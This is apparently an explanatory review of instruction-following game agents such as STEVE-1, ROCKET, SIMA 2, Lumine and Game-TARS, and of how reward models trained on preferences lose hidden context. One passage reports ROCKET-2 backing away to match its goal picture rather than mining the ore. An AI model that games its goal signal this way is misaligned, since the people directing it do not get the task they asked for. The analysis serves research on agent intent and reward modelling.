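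The wording of the prompt greatly affected how much dirt STEVE-1 collected. It collected 9.2 blocks on average with "get dirt" and 26.7 with "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". The longer prompt strings together terms related to the task, as people do with image generators. Apart from the request for a large amount, a human helper would learn almost nothing more from it. It probably works by moving the embedding closer to clips of digging, so a player can get more of a behaviour by repeating herself, without explaining any better what she wants.

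Directly prompting the agent to build a tower or make planks almost never worked. The researchers also tried prompt chaining, in which a person splits the task into parts and gives them to the agent one at a time. They set the goal to collecting dirt for the first 1,500 steps and building a tower for the next 1,500, and the agent built a tower in 50% of runs. When the goal was wood first and then planks, it succeeded in 70%. In both cases the researchers, not the agent, had worked out that the materials must come first.

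A planner can break a long goal into subgoals for the agent. *CrafterDojo* (2025) reimplemented the STEVE-1 method in Crafter, a simpler survival game. When the agent received only the final goal, it never made an iron pickaxe. When the better of two planners gave it one subgoal at a time, it made one in 44% of runs but got a diamond in only 7%.

### What a short clip leaves out

A clip can include details the player never meant. After more training, STEVE-1 sometimes responded to the direct tower prompt by gathering logs and building a small tower from them. Lifshitz and colleagues think this happened because the tower in their example clip was made of logs. The word "tower" doesn't specify a material, but a video of a tower has to show one. The agent can also interpret a clip too loosely. When the clip showed someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch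 that. The researchers point out that this is useful when there is no cow nearby and harmful when there is.

Prohibitions are hard to express as video because a clip of a player not doing something shows her doing something else. "Do not hit the trader" might become footage of a player standing near a trader, which would also suit "talk to the trader" or "follow the trader". STEVE-1 did pick up something like a prohibition in one case. When the example clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. The researchers wanted the opposite, so they moved their automatically chosen clips a fraction of a second later to usually include the break. A clip can show a player stopping short of breaking a block, but it can't show a ban on attacking someone who hasn't arrived yet. Prohibitions have since become a research topic in robotics, as in *Tell Robot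 What Not to Do* (2026).

An instruction with "unless" requires different behaviour in different situations. If a player says "chop the tree unless there are bees in it", a clip can show the tree being chopped or left alone. Someone could check for bees first and then choose the clip, but they would be applying the condition for the agent.

An instruction containing "until" needs an end point, but a clip of less than a second doesn't show one. Digging looks much the same in it whether the player wants three blocks or a quarry. STEVE-1 has no test for whether it has finished and pursues a goal until another replaces it, which is why the chained prompts switched after a fixed number of steps. Goal images have the same problem. *Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) used a separate program to keep count when its agent had to mine three diamond ores.

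Knowing the reason for an instruction matters most when the situation changes. Suppose a player says "keep that zombie busy, I'm digging a pit for it", and the zombie then wanders towards the pit by itself. A companion who understood the reason would let it keep walking, but an agent whose goal is a clip of fighting a zombie would chase and fight it.

### Longer videos and marked objects

Several later agents also used pictures as goals but changed what the pictures contain. *GROOT* (2023) follows a reference gameplay video and learns its own embedding of such videos, without text labels. It won 70% of its comparisons with the best earlier general agent. A longer video can show an order of events, but Seo and Yoon point out that it also mixes the target with the demonstrator's habits and the surrounding landscape. *GROOT-2* (2024) also accepts text. It did about as well with text goals as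 with video goals on most of 100 Minecraft tasks, whereas STEVE-1 had often done worse with text.

In *ROCKET-1* (2024), the goal is an object marked in the agent's current view. A person or a vision-language model points at the object, and a second model outlines it and tracks it from frame to frame. The agent placed an oak door on a diamond block in 91% of attempts, something none of the other agents tested could do. *ROCKET-2* (2025) lets a person mark the object in another camera's view, so a player could mark something from where she is standing. It was usually three to six times faster than *ROCKET-1*.

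A mark identifies which object the player means. If two armed strangers approach and the player marks one, the mark shows the agent which of them she means without any words, but not whether she has agreed to a duel with him.

Marks in the current view also fail when the target is out of sight. Seo and Yoon tested this by starting each task with the target hidden and other kinds of object around. Their agent, Attacca, gets a marked picture of the same kind of object from a different world. They trained the other agents further on the same 1,160 human demonstrations and ran each 200 times per task. A run counted as a success only if the agent did what was asked without breaking, killing or building on the wrong kind of thing.

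| Agent | Form of the goal | Mine | Hunt | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | Text | 0.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| STEVE-1 | Video clip | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| GROOT | Video | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| ROCKET-1 | Mark in current view | 2% | 18% | 4.5% |
| ROCKET-2 | Mark in current view | 5% | 20% | 1.5% |
| ROCKET-2 | Marked picture from another world | 23.5% | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| Attacca | Marked picture from another world | 39% | 47.5% | 47% |

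STEVE-1 scores so low partly because the test requires a search that its ten-second goals never covered. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because both agents had the same data, goals and starting weights.

An agent trained on hindsight goals can learn to reproduce the goal picture instead of completing the task, as ROCKET-2 sometimes did. In one run, Seo and Yoon gave it a picture of diamond ore taken from a distance. It walked up to the ore, then backed away until its view matched the picture and stopped without mining anything. ROCKET-2's goal pictures in training came from the same recordings it was imitating, so reproducing the picture had usually been a good way to reach the target. Across 100 runs per condition, it succeeded 75% of the time when the picture was taken close to the target and 24% when it was taken from far away. Attacca, whose training pictures always came from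 other worlds, succeeded 89% of the time in both conditions, and matching the view could never have helped it during training.

The change is a disadvantage for a player who cares about one particular animal or person. Attacca trains on pictures of other members of the same class, so when the goal is a sheep, any sheep will satisfy it. ROCKET-1's mark can pick out her neighbour's sheep, but only while it is on the screen.

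### Back to language

Tang and colleagues dropped the clip. Their policy receives the subtask as text, so it still has the words when it chooses an action. A general vision-language model acts as the planner and picks subtasks one at a time from a list. Each entry specifies when the subtask applies, what completion and failure look like, and how long to try. The system can therefore represent conditions such as "unless" and "until", though so far these concern the game and the agent's abilities, not what a player would mind.

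A separate detector identifies when each subtask is complete. On a balanced set of 4,674 moments from human play, it was correct 86% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this. When the detector signals completion, the planner's software checks recent frames and then moves on, tries again or makes a new plan. With the same policy, the full system succeeded on 25% of attempts across 14 long tasks, compared with 10.7% for a version that moved to the next subtask after a fixed time, much as STEVE-1's chained prompts did.

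Tang and colleagues' agent has an uneven lead over other recent agents. On OpenHA, a second benchmark of short tasks, it averages 37.4%, far above STEVE-1's 4.4% but only slightly above the best earlier agent's 36.8%. In the long tasks, it does best at gathering resources and crafting, where it succeeds 42.9% of the time, but it succeeds in only 14.3% of tasks with open-ended goals.

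## SIMA and SIMA 2: learning instructions from people and reasoning about them

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents also receive the player's words directly, and they work in many games instead of one. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) described the first version, SIMA 1. The agent took in screen images and a text instruction and produced key presses and mouse movements, eight actions at a time. The researchers trained it by behavioural cloning in several 3D worlds, including the space exploration game No Man's Sky and the Viking survival game Valheim.

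The SIMA 1 project concentrated on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. Short tasks recur from game to game, so an agent that learns to walk to a visible object in one world can often do it in another. SIMA 1, which was trained across games, scored 67% higher on average than agents trained in only one environment. Because the instructions are short, the user has to do the planning and break larger goals into steps of about ten seconds.

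On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA 1 succeeded 34% of the time and experienced human players 60%. A version that never received any language still succeeded 11% of the time, presumably by doing the obvious thing to do in the scene.

All of these results come from single-player games, and the researchers left out games with extreme violence. When a user told SIMA 1 to attack something, the target would have been a creature or character that the computer controlled. SIMA 1 therefore never had to distinguish an armed robber from a friend who had agreed to a duel.

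### Captions written afterwards and orders given beforehand

SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 both learned from two kinds of labelled human play. In the first, one person plays freely and someone describes the recording later; for SIMA 2, the player wrote the descriptions. In the second, which the researchers call setter-solver play, two people share one view of the game. The setter watches and gives instructions while the solver controls the game.

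The SIMA Team prefers the second kind for teaching the link between words and actions, because the solver acts in response to the instruction. Captioning free play is a form of hindsight relabelling that uses a sentence where STEVE-1 uses a video clip.

Whether the instruction comes before or after the play matters most when the instruction turns out to be a bad idea. Suppose a setter says "jump across the gap", and the solver walks to the edge, sees that it is too wide and goes looking for a bridge. The recording then shows a person departing from an instruction for a good reason. Captioned free play can't contain such an example, because the same walk would get a caption that matches it, such as "looks for a bridge". Setter-solver recordings are therefore more promising for teaching an agent when not to follow an instruction, provided that nobody filters out the solver's detour as a failed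 attempt. Both SIMA projects filtered their recordings for quality, and neither paper reports how the filtering treated cases like this.

Setter-solver play has its own gap. The two people have only one avatar, which the solver controls, so the setter has no body in the game. "Protect me" would mean nothing in such a session because the solver would have no one to stand beside. The setter also has no wall that the solver might spoil and no trader she has been waiting for. She can want things to happen in the game, but she is directing the solver's play rather than playing alongside a companion.

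### One instruction at a time

For most of its data, the SIMA Team cut the recordings into "spans". A span is a stretch of video and actions that goes with a single instruction. In symbols, where y₁ to yₖ are the instructions so far and the current span began at step b, the full session would let the model learn

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, y₁, …, yₖ)

whereas the span leaves

π(aₜ | o_b, …, oₜ, yₖ).

The earlier instructions are gone, and so is everything the player saw before step b.

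In an invented session, the setter mentions that they are saving the oak for a boat. A minute later she says "get some firewood", and the solver walks past two oaks to a birch. The span for the second instruction includes the request and the walk but omits the earlier remark that explains why the solver passed the oaks. An agent that learns from many such spans may develop a slight preference for birch in every forest, but it will not learn that a player can set wood aside.

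Cancelled orders cause a similar problem. If the setter says "catch that horse" and then "stop, it belongs to the village", the cut puts the chase in one span and the stop in another. The first span then looks like an ordinary, slightly short chase, with nothing to show that the horse belongs to the village. That information is in a different training example, which no longer shows the order that was cancelled.

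Cutting the data into short examples reduces the compute needed for training and lets the researchers mix the examples in any proportion. SIMA 2 also recovers some of the missing context, because earlier instructions remain available to it as it plays, and a small part of its training data contains chains of instructions and tasks that need memory. Even so, the SIMA Team reports in an appendix that the instructions SIMA 2 can follow on its own are "often tied to the immediate task rather than past user input". The team doesn't give a cause, but training mostly on single-instruction spans could produce this, and so could the short memory that SIMA 2 keeps in order to react quickly.

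### What Gemini adds, and who writes the reasoning

SIMA 1 learned language from scratch, so it could interpret little beyond the vocabulary of its training recordings. SIMA 2, which the SIMA Team described in December 2025, starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's general-purpose Gemini family that can already interpret a wide range of text and images. The team trained it further on a mix of gameplay and ordinary Gemini data, because a model trained only on key presses for long enough tends to lose its ability to converse and reason.

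After training, SIMA 2 still scored lower than the original model on three tests, by 8.4% on coding, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on hard science questions, each as a share of the original score. The team calls this a minor regression, though the 19.5% drop seems more than minor. None of the tests measures understanding of people, so they don't show how well SIMA 2 kept whatever Gemini had learned about what players tend to want.

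Recordings of human players show what they did but not what they were thinking, and most contain no conversation. To teach SIMA 2 to think and talk while playing, the team created what it calls bridge data. It selected a fairly small number of good recordings, each with one instruction and a successful outcome, and had the larger Gemini Pro model add thoughts and remarks that an agent might have produced. These had to be consistent with what was visible on the screen at the time.

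The thoughts in the bridge data are thus plausible reasons written by a model that knew how the episode ended. If a player spared a deer because she was low on arrows, Gemini Pro might write that the deer was too far away, and the example would teach the agent to reason about distance. The selection of examples also biases the training towards obedience. The team says the examples cover error correction, memory and long tasks, among other abilities, but in every example the agent ends up doing what the instruction asked. An example in which the agent stopped halfway because it thought the player no longer wanted the task done would have been excluded.

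The team then trained SIMA 2 with reinforcement learning. They put contractors into random game states and asked them to suggest things a player could do. They kept the tasks that a person could finish in the time allowed and paired each with an automated check. SIMA 2 earned a reward when it passed the check or correctly answered a question about the scene. Some tasks gave extra rewards for following instructions closely. This training makes the agent more dependable, but it probably also makes it less likely to drop an instruction that no longer fits the situation, because dropping it would fail the check.

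### From "ripe tomato" to key presses

In one of the team's examples, a user types "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato" while SIMA 2 is standing in a street. The model receives the instruction together with the recent frames. It first writes a line of reasoning, hidden from the user, that links the description to the colour red and picks out "the red house down the street on the right". This line is added to the model's input. SIMA 2 then writes a reply to the user and a string of text that encodes key presses and mouse movements, which a simple program turns into real ones. As new frames arrive, it keeps writing actions until it reaches the house.

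We can write this in the same form as STEVE-1's two steps, with r for the line of reasoning:

p(r, a | o, y) = p(r | o, y) · p(a | o, y, r)

Unlike in STEVE-1, the first factor includes the observations o, so the model interprets the instruction while seeing the street. The second factor includes the instruction y, so any details the reasoning omits are still available. In principle, this removes STEVE-1's bottleneck.

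How much Gemini's world knowledge helps depends on what is missing from the instruction. The tomato sentence is roundabout but not underspecified, because anyone who knows the colour of ripe tomatoes and can see one red house knows what to do, and Gemini has that knowledge. The same goes for the team's other examples, such as an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji, or instructions in German and Mandarin to an agent that learned to act only from English ones. But an agent told "protect me" can't learn from world knowledge that the two players agreed to a duel yesterday.

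SIMA 2 can also act to gather information. When a user in No Man's Sky asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of, it walked over, read the label that appeared on the screen and reported that they were plants containing carbon. An agent that does this could inspect the figure on the hill before drawing a sword. But the user in this example had asked for information, so it doesn't show whether SIMA 2 would investigate first if simply told to attack.

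### A slower model that gives the orders

SIMA 2 has to act quickly, which limits how much it can think, so the SIMA Team built it on the small model. In a further experiment, the team had Gemini Pro direct SIMA 2. Every k steps, Gemini Pro looks at the recent video and sends an instruction in plain language, which SIMA 2 carries out in the meantime. Gemini Pro also writes itself a summary to read at its next turn, so it can retain information from video it no longer sees. Tang and colleagues' 2026 Minecraft agent divides the work in much the same way.

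With Gemini Pro in charge, the pair built a campfire by following a diagram. They also followed a user's instruction to reverse later commands: "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you." The agent then went left when told to go right and stayed on the ground when told to jump. This is progress on using the earlier context that the spans left out, because an instruction from earlier in the session changed the meaning of every later one.

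At the end of the session, the user typed that it had been nice to play, and the agent answered that it had not enjoyed playing. The team counts the session as a success, and the reply is a good joke. But the user may just have been saying goodbye. A rule about instructions doesn't obviously cover a farewell, and a human partner would have had to judge whether the game was still going.

The arrangement introduces a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that k steps take five seconds and the player's friend bows to open a duel one second after Gemini Pro's last turn. Unless SIMA 2 detects the bow itself, it will go on protecting the player for another four seconds, plus however long Gemini Pro takes to respond. The arrangement can also lose information. Gemini Pro may have inferred that the stranger is a trader and that the player wants his goods, but if it sends only "stay close to the player",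 SIMA 2 doesn't receive the reason and will stay close to her even if she walks off and leaves the trader alone with a wolf.

### How often SIMA 2 succeeds

In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, both on tasks that people judged from recordings and on tasks that a program judged. The SIMA Team had made the tests harder since 2024, so SIMA 1's new scores are lower than its old ones. The comparison uses the new scores, not older ones such as SIMA 1's 34% in No Man's Sky.

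SIMA 2 comes close to experienced human players in several kinds of task, such as handling objects, partly because time limits lowered the human scores. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people often ran out of time because they weren't ready or the connection lagged. When the team removed the limit, the human scores rose.

Combat remains one of SIMA 2's weaker areas. The team gives the example of hunting deer in Valheim, where the hunter has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, then give chase if the deer bolts. The other combat tasks it lists are fighting a greyling (a small forest monster) and hunting a hog. In all three, it is clear that the agent should attack, so the tasks test whether it can bring the target down.

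Without training on gameplay, the Gemini models rarely succeeded at the same program-scored tasks, even though the team put considerable effort into the prompts. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and Gemini Pro 7.0%. The low scores show that, in these models, knowing what a tomato looks like was quite separate from being able to steer an avatar to a red house. These were 2025 models using a keyboard and mouse, and newer ones may do better. The agents that beat Minecraft in 2026 avoided much of the difficulty by writing programs to move their avatars.

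The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games held out of training. In ASKA, a Viking game about building a village, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something at its feet. In Minecraft, the team used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo collection. SIMA 1 managed two of them, digging up dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26. These numbers count the kinds of task each agent could do, so 26 out of 50 is not a 52% success rate.

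The team also recruited people who played video games but had never played these two, and recorded their first attempts. These players succeeded in about 19% of attempts on a subset of 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% on a subset of 25 ASKA tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the performance of people new to such a game, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People failed mostly because they ran out of time, while the agents failed because they searched badly. People also learned so fast that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks.

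### The claim that SIMA 2 understands intent

The SIMA Team writes in the paper's introduction that SIMA 2 can "understand a user's intent". The success rates don't measure whether it understands anything the user wants but hasn't said, because the instruction in each scored task states everything the imaginary user wants. An agent that always did promptly what it was told, and nothing unnecessary, would get full marks, but it would also kill the trader.

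So the figures don't measure whether SIMA 2 notices that an instructed action has become unwanted. Suppose the user says "hunt that deer", and as the agent creeps up, another player arrives and puts a lead on the animal. A good companion would stop or at least hesitate. Some of the project's tests are similar, but in the deer example the task is unfinished and nobody has mentioned the change. SIMA 1 had to switch when a new instruction interrupted an old one, so the user told the agent what to do next. SIMA 2 had to keep still after finishing certain tasks, when there was nothing left to do.

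The rest of the evidence is a set of examples the team chose: the tomato, the eggs, the emojis and the reversed commands. The team doesn't report how many similar attempts failed. The examples show that SIMA 2 can do these things at least sometimes, and SIMA 1 couldn't do any of them. In a game of 21 questions, SIMA 2 and Gemini Pro worked out which object a user had in mind by exploring and asking her questions. This comes closest to finding out something unsaid, but the user had picked a single object in advance and agreed to answer truthfully, unlike a player who tells her companion to build something nice by the river.

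The examples support the claim if it means that SIMA 2 can interpret indirect or unusual wording. Supporting the stronger meaning would require a test that gives the agent the same words in situations that differ only in what the player wants, and counts how often it gets each one right. Few outsiders have been able to run such a test, because the team announced SIMA 2 as a limited research preview, with early access for a small group of academics and game developers.

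### Getting at the player's reasons

SIMA 2's thoughts came from a model that watched the recordings afterwards, but people supplied the thoughts for two agents that the technology company ByteDance published in autumn 2025.

*Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that plays Genshin Impact, a large fantasy adventure game. Its training began with 1,731 hours of unlabelled play. Labelling all of it would have been expensive, and the researchers doubted it was possible, since players in an open world may wander with no particular aim. They kept the wandering because it exposed the agent to unusual situations.

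Lumine instead took its instructions from moments when players switched activities. Annotators sorted 165 hours of play into 38 kinds of activity, and a small model learned to do the same for the remainder. The researchers then took four seconds of video around each switch and had GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, write a fitting instruction. They focused on switches because, before it was trained on instructions, the agent readily dealt with whatever was near it but struggled to break off and go somewhere else. This method is more selective than STEVE-1's random jumps, but it would still miss a change of purpose within a single activity, as when a player who has been fighting to save a village carries on fighting for the loot.

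For the reasoning data, annotators watched 15 hours of people playing the first chapter of the story and wrote first-person thoughts wherever the player seemed to make a decision. They wrote about 15,000 thoughts, or roughly one every three seconds. In this last stage of training, the thoughts replace the instructions, so the finished agent generates a thought about what to do next and then acts on it.

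Lumine's results cover much longer stretches of play than SIMA 1's ten seconds. It completed more than 80% of short instructed tasks and finished the five-hour opening storyline about as efficiently as people do. Without further training, it also completed a five-hour chapter of another game, Honkai: Star Rail. However, these are story missions, in which the game keeps displaying the next objective. The displayed objectives help annotators guess a player's reasons fairly well, and they also let the agent play for hours without having to infer anyone's intent.

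Lumine's memory would be a problem when playing with other people. It holds only the last 20 frames, which cover four seconds, and the most recent thought. If a player asked Lumine to leave the trader's goods alone, it would remember the request only as long as each new thought repeated it. The researchers note that the design could keep more than one thought.

*Game-TARS* addresses the problem of guessed reasons, describing it as nearly impossible to reconstruct a player's thoughts afterwards. ByteDance's researchers therefore asked players to think aloud into a microphone as they played, at three or more important moments a minute. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model cleaned up the transcript.

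| Where the words come from | Agent | When |
|---|---|---|
| The player describes her own free play | SIMA 2 | Afterwards |
| A setter instructs a solver | SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 | Beforehand |
| Gemini Pro writes thoughts to fit a successful recording | SIMA 2 | Afterwards |
| Annotators write thoughts for other people's play | *Lumine* | Afterwards |
| The player thinks aloud | *Game-TARS* | During play |

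Thinking aloud is the only one of these methods that records players' own reasons while they are acting on them, but it changes how they play. Some players stopped moving while they talked, which left many thoughts paired with moments when nothing happened. Other thoughts were too general to explain any particular key press.

The researchers dealt with this by generating new thoughts for moments at which the agent, acting without reasoning, failed to predict what the player did. For each moment, the agent wrote a candidate thought and predicted the action again, and the researchers kept the thought only if the prediction now matched. This selects thoughts that lead to the right key, which an agent needs to play well, but a false reason can pass this test as easily as a true one. If a player hits a zombie because she wants what it drops, the agent would predict the same mouse click from the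 thought "I have to defend myself." The two reasons lead to different predictions only later, when a zombie wanders off and wanting the drop is a reason to follow it but self-defense is not.

Game-TARS is a strong player. In Minecraft, which was part of its training, its better version completed 72% of movement and object-handling tasks and 66% of combat tasks, compared with 8% and 4% for STEVE-1.

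More reasoning did not always improve performance. The agent succeeded in 55% of Minecraft tasks with no reasoning, 63% when it reasoned at selected moments and 45% when it had to reason at every step. In the shooting game Doom, constant reasoning cut its score from 13.2 to 7.2. Part of the loss came from delay, and part came from the agent wrongly concluding that it had reached its goal and giving up. A mistaken belief about the player could do similar damage if the agent wrote it down early and kept reasoning from it.

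### Learning to wait

Sometimes the right response to "protect me" is to stand still and watch. This is hard to learn from recordings because players spend so much time doing nothing, or holding down the same key, that a model can get a good training score by repeating its last action.

*Lumine* dropped 95% of the idle moments from its first two stages of training. It kept them in the last stage so that the agent could learn to wait at important points, but that stage had only 15 hours of play.

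*Game-TARS* keeps every moment and gives repeated actions less weight. The first time an action occurs it counts fully, the next time half as much, then a quarter, and so on:

ωₜ = (1/2)^(k − 1)

where k is the number of steps in a row that the action has now lasted. This improved the agent's success in combat from 14.5% to 22.2% in a comparison that changed nothing else. Now take a player who freezes for five seconds while an armed stranger walks past. At ten actions a second she stands still for 50 steps, and together they count for just under 2, about as much as two separate key presses. The decision to stop keeps its full weight, so the agent can still learn when to freeze. It gets much less practice in staying frozen until the stranger has gone.

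The SIMA Team included steps with no action in its bridge data to teach SIMA 2 to stay still once it has finished a task. A companion that learned to wait only from examples like these would have learned to wait after finishing a task, but a player with a trader coming over the hill needs it to wait in the middle of one.

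## How feedback and reward models lose the context

A player who sees her companion stand beside her while a trader approaches can tell that it did well. Judgements like hers could therefore teach agents what they learn poorly from recordings, such as when to wait. But reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts, and people don't want to watch them all, so a reward model must supply most of the judgements. The reward model usually receives less information than the people whose judgements it learns from.

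### Training an agent to take one jump pad

Jelley and colleagues applied the whole procedure to their Bleeding Edge agent, which had reached a jump pad in 56% of runs after cloning alone. Its policy has 103 million parameters and takes the last 32 frames, or about three seconds, as input. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 300 successful recordings, 100 for each pad, all with the character it would play in the test. The agent then reached a pad in 89% of runs and divided those runs more evenly among the three pads.

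To make the fine-tuned agent prefer one pad, the researchers ran it 2,400 times and set aside 1,000 runs for training a reward model. They ranked the runs with a simple rule instead of human judgments. Runs that reached the chosen pad came first, those that reached another pad came second and those that reached none came last. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher. The researchers used these synthetic preferences to study the effect of the amount of feedback without the noise of human labels.

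The reward model gives each run A a score R(A), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one run to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Two options with equal scores have even odds of being preferred, and a gap of 2.2 gives the higher-scoring one odds of about 9 to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Jelley and colleagues built the reward model on top of the fine-tuned agent, reusing what the agent had learned about the game's images. After training on about 100 comparisons, which a person could make in under an hour, the reward model ranked more than 90% of unseen pairs correctly.

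The researchers then trained the agent with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. The agent plays a whole run, the reward model scores it, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. After 9,600 runs, or about a day of play, the agent consistently went to the left pad. When the researchers chose the right-hand pad instead, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time.

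The difference came from where the runs began. Players start at one of four points, two of them on the right. Of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right pad, only 1% had started on the right. The agent therefore hardly ever reached the rewarded pad in the half of its runs that started there, and REINFORCE can strengthen only behavior that the agent tries. The researchers solved this by first having the agent imitate the 20% of training runs that the reward model scored highest. After that, it learned to reach either pad almost every time.

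The same imbalance seems to have caused errors in a weaker reward model, which used random projections of the images instead of the agent's own representation. Its accuracy for the right pad fell to about 20% as the number of comparisons grew. Jelley and colleagues suspect that it had learned to favour short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right pad began, instead of runs that ended at the right pad.

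### What the experiment decided in advance

Players have reason to choose a different pad depending on where the other team is, but Jelley and colleagues gave their agent the same target in every run. They chose this part of the game to isolate the problem of getting a policy with several behaviors to keep only one. A fixed target also makes successes easy to count.

That is a reasonable way to test a training method, but it removes the decision a teammate would face in a match. The value of an action, r(s, a; m, g), no longer depends on where the opponents are. The researchers also fixed the character and the preference for speed, and each run began with no memory of earlier play.

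Suppose a designer wanted the agent to go left when the opponents held the right side of the map, and right when they held the left. A labelling program could look up the opponents' positions in the game, but the reward model receives at most 100 frames, or ten seconds, of the agent crossing its own island. If the opponents were out of view, two runs that looked the same could need opposite labels.

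### One score for two modes

Suppose raters compare pairs of clips in which the companion either attacks the armed stranger or holds back. 70% of the comparisons come from duels between two pairs of players, where the raters prefer attacking 90% of the time. The other 30% come from cooperative play, where the raters prefer attacking 10% of the time. The raters know the mode, but the reward model receives only the clips, which look the same in both modes.

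Over all comparisons, the share that favours attacking is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a share p into a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives the following results:

| Input to the reward model | Share preferring attack | Reward gap in favour of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 66% | +0.66 |
| Clips, marked as a duel | 90% | +2.2 |
| Clips, marked as cooperative play | 10% | −2.2 |

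An agent that maximises the score from the first row will attack in both modes. Nine out of ten judgements agree within each mode, so the 66% is not a sign of careless raters, though it could look like one on its own. Collecting more comparisons in the same way would only make the estimate of 0.66 more precise.

The score can also be wrong on average. In the earlier example, attacking was worth +1 in a duel and −5 in cooperative play, while holding back was worth −1 and +1. If 70% of encounters are duels, attacking averages −0.8 and holding back −0.4, so an agent that cannot tell the modes apart should hold back. The reward model still scores attacking higher because each comparison records only which clip the rater preferred, not how strongly.

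Raters may be more consistent when a mistake is worse, in which case their choices would carry some information about how bad it is. But even if they followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with these payoffs as the scores, they would prefer attacking in 88% of the duel comparisons and 0.2% of the cooperative ones, and the overall share would still be 62%. The cooperative share cannot fall below zero, so a larger penalty for killing a friend would barely change the overall share.

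### When the images give the mode away

The reward model does not need a label if it can work out the mode from the frames. A countdown, a banner or an arena may be enough. Let q be the probability that the clip shows a duel, given everything visible in it. The expected share preferring attack is then

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

When a banner shows conclusively whether a duel is taking place, q is 0 or 1 and the model can learn the full gap of 2.2 in the right direction. Weaker evidence gives a smaller gap, about +1.5 in an arena where a duel is 90% likely and −0.66 in a setting where a duel is 30% likely.

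If the two sides agreed over voice chat an hour earlier to fight, the frames may contain no trace of the agreement. In that case, q stays at 0.7, and a larger model would do no better. If they bowed to each other on screen just before the clip began, a clip that started earlier would show this evidence.

A visible clue can also mislead. If every duel in the feedback took place in an arena, the reward model might learn to reward attacks in arenas, even during a cooperative game. The pad-scoring model that apparently learned a starting point may have made this kind of mistake.

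All of this assumes that the raters know the mode. A rater who sees only the clip has to guess the mode, and her label reflects that guess. Adding the true mode to the reward model's input afterwards would not help much, because her labels never depended on it. The raters have to know the mode when they judge, and the reward model has to receive it as well.

### How a reward model adds up conflicting judgements

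*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as information that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. The game mode fits this definition. So does the rater's identity when raters have different tastes, or the question the rater was answering when developers combine data collected for different purposes. The paper even counts a rater's momentary carelessness as hidden context.

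They proved that standard Bradley-Terry training combines such judgements in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule, so the reward model ranks each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores.

With two options, this amounts to majority rule. With more, the relative ranking of two options can depend on a third. For simplicity, suppose raters in each mode agree completely. In duels, they rank the companion's options, from best to worst, as attack, hold back, flee, hide. In cooperative play, their order is hold back, flee, hide, attack. Duels again make up 70% of the comparisons.

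| Options in the comparisons | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, hold back | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Attack, hold back, flee | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Attack, hold back, flee, hide | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Attacking beats every alternative in duels and none in cooperative play, so its count stays at 0.70. Holding back gains when fleeing or hiding is added because raters in both modes prefer it to either one. Once hiding is among the options, holding back scores higher than attacking, although no rater has changed her mind about which of the two is better. How the agent learns to treat the stranger can therefore depend on which other behaviours happened to appear in the clips.

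The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the four-option case, a rater who wants an aggressive companion could falsely claim to prefer hiding to holding back, which would lower the score of holding back, the main rival to attacking.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model still ranks the options by their average value if the context affects each option's value independently and in the same way, as ordinary random error might. The game mode doesn't meet this condition. In the payoff example, it changes the value of attacking by 6 points and the value of holding back by 2, in opposite directions.

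They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings could recover this ranking if raters could report their values accurately, for example by rating an attack on a friend −5.

It is less clear that developers should want average value. The Borda count tends to give less weight to very strong likes and dislikes. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well-off and would mildly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, and they outvote the few who badly need the information. But the researchers also warn that serving whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. On a game server, developers might face the same choice between many players who slightly enjoy raids and a few who would lose everything they had built.

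### Recording the context, or measuring the disagreement

The most direct remedy is to store the context with each comparison and give it to the reward model. A game server can often supply the formal mode, such as duel or survival, very easily, but not an understanding between friends that nobody typed. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which raters interpret the labelling instructions differently without anyone noticing.

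Their own remedy, distributional preference learning, does not need a record of the context. Instead of a single score, the reward model gives each option a range of possible scores. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people's judgements of an option vary for reasons that the input doesn't show, the model can account for this with a larger σ.

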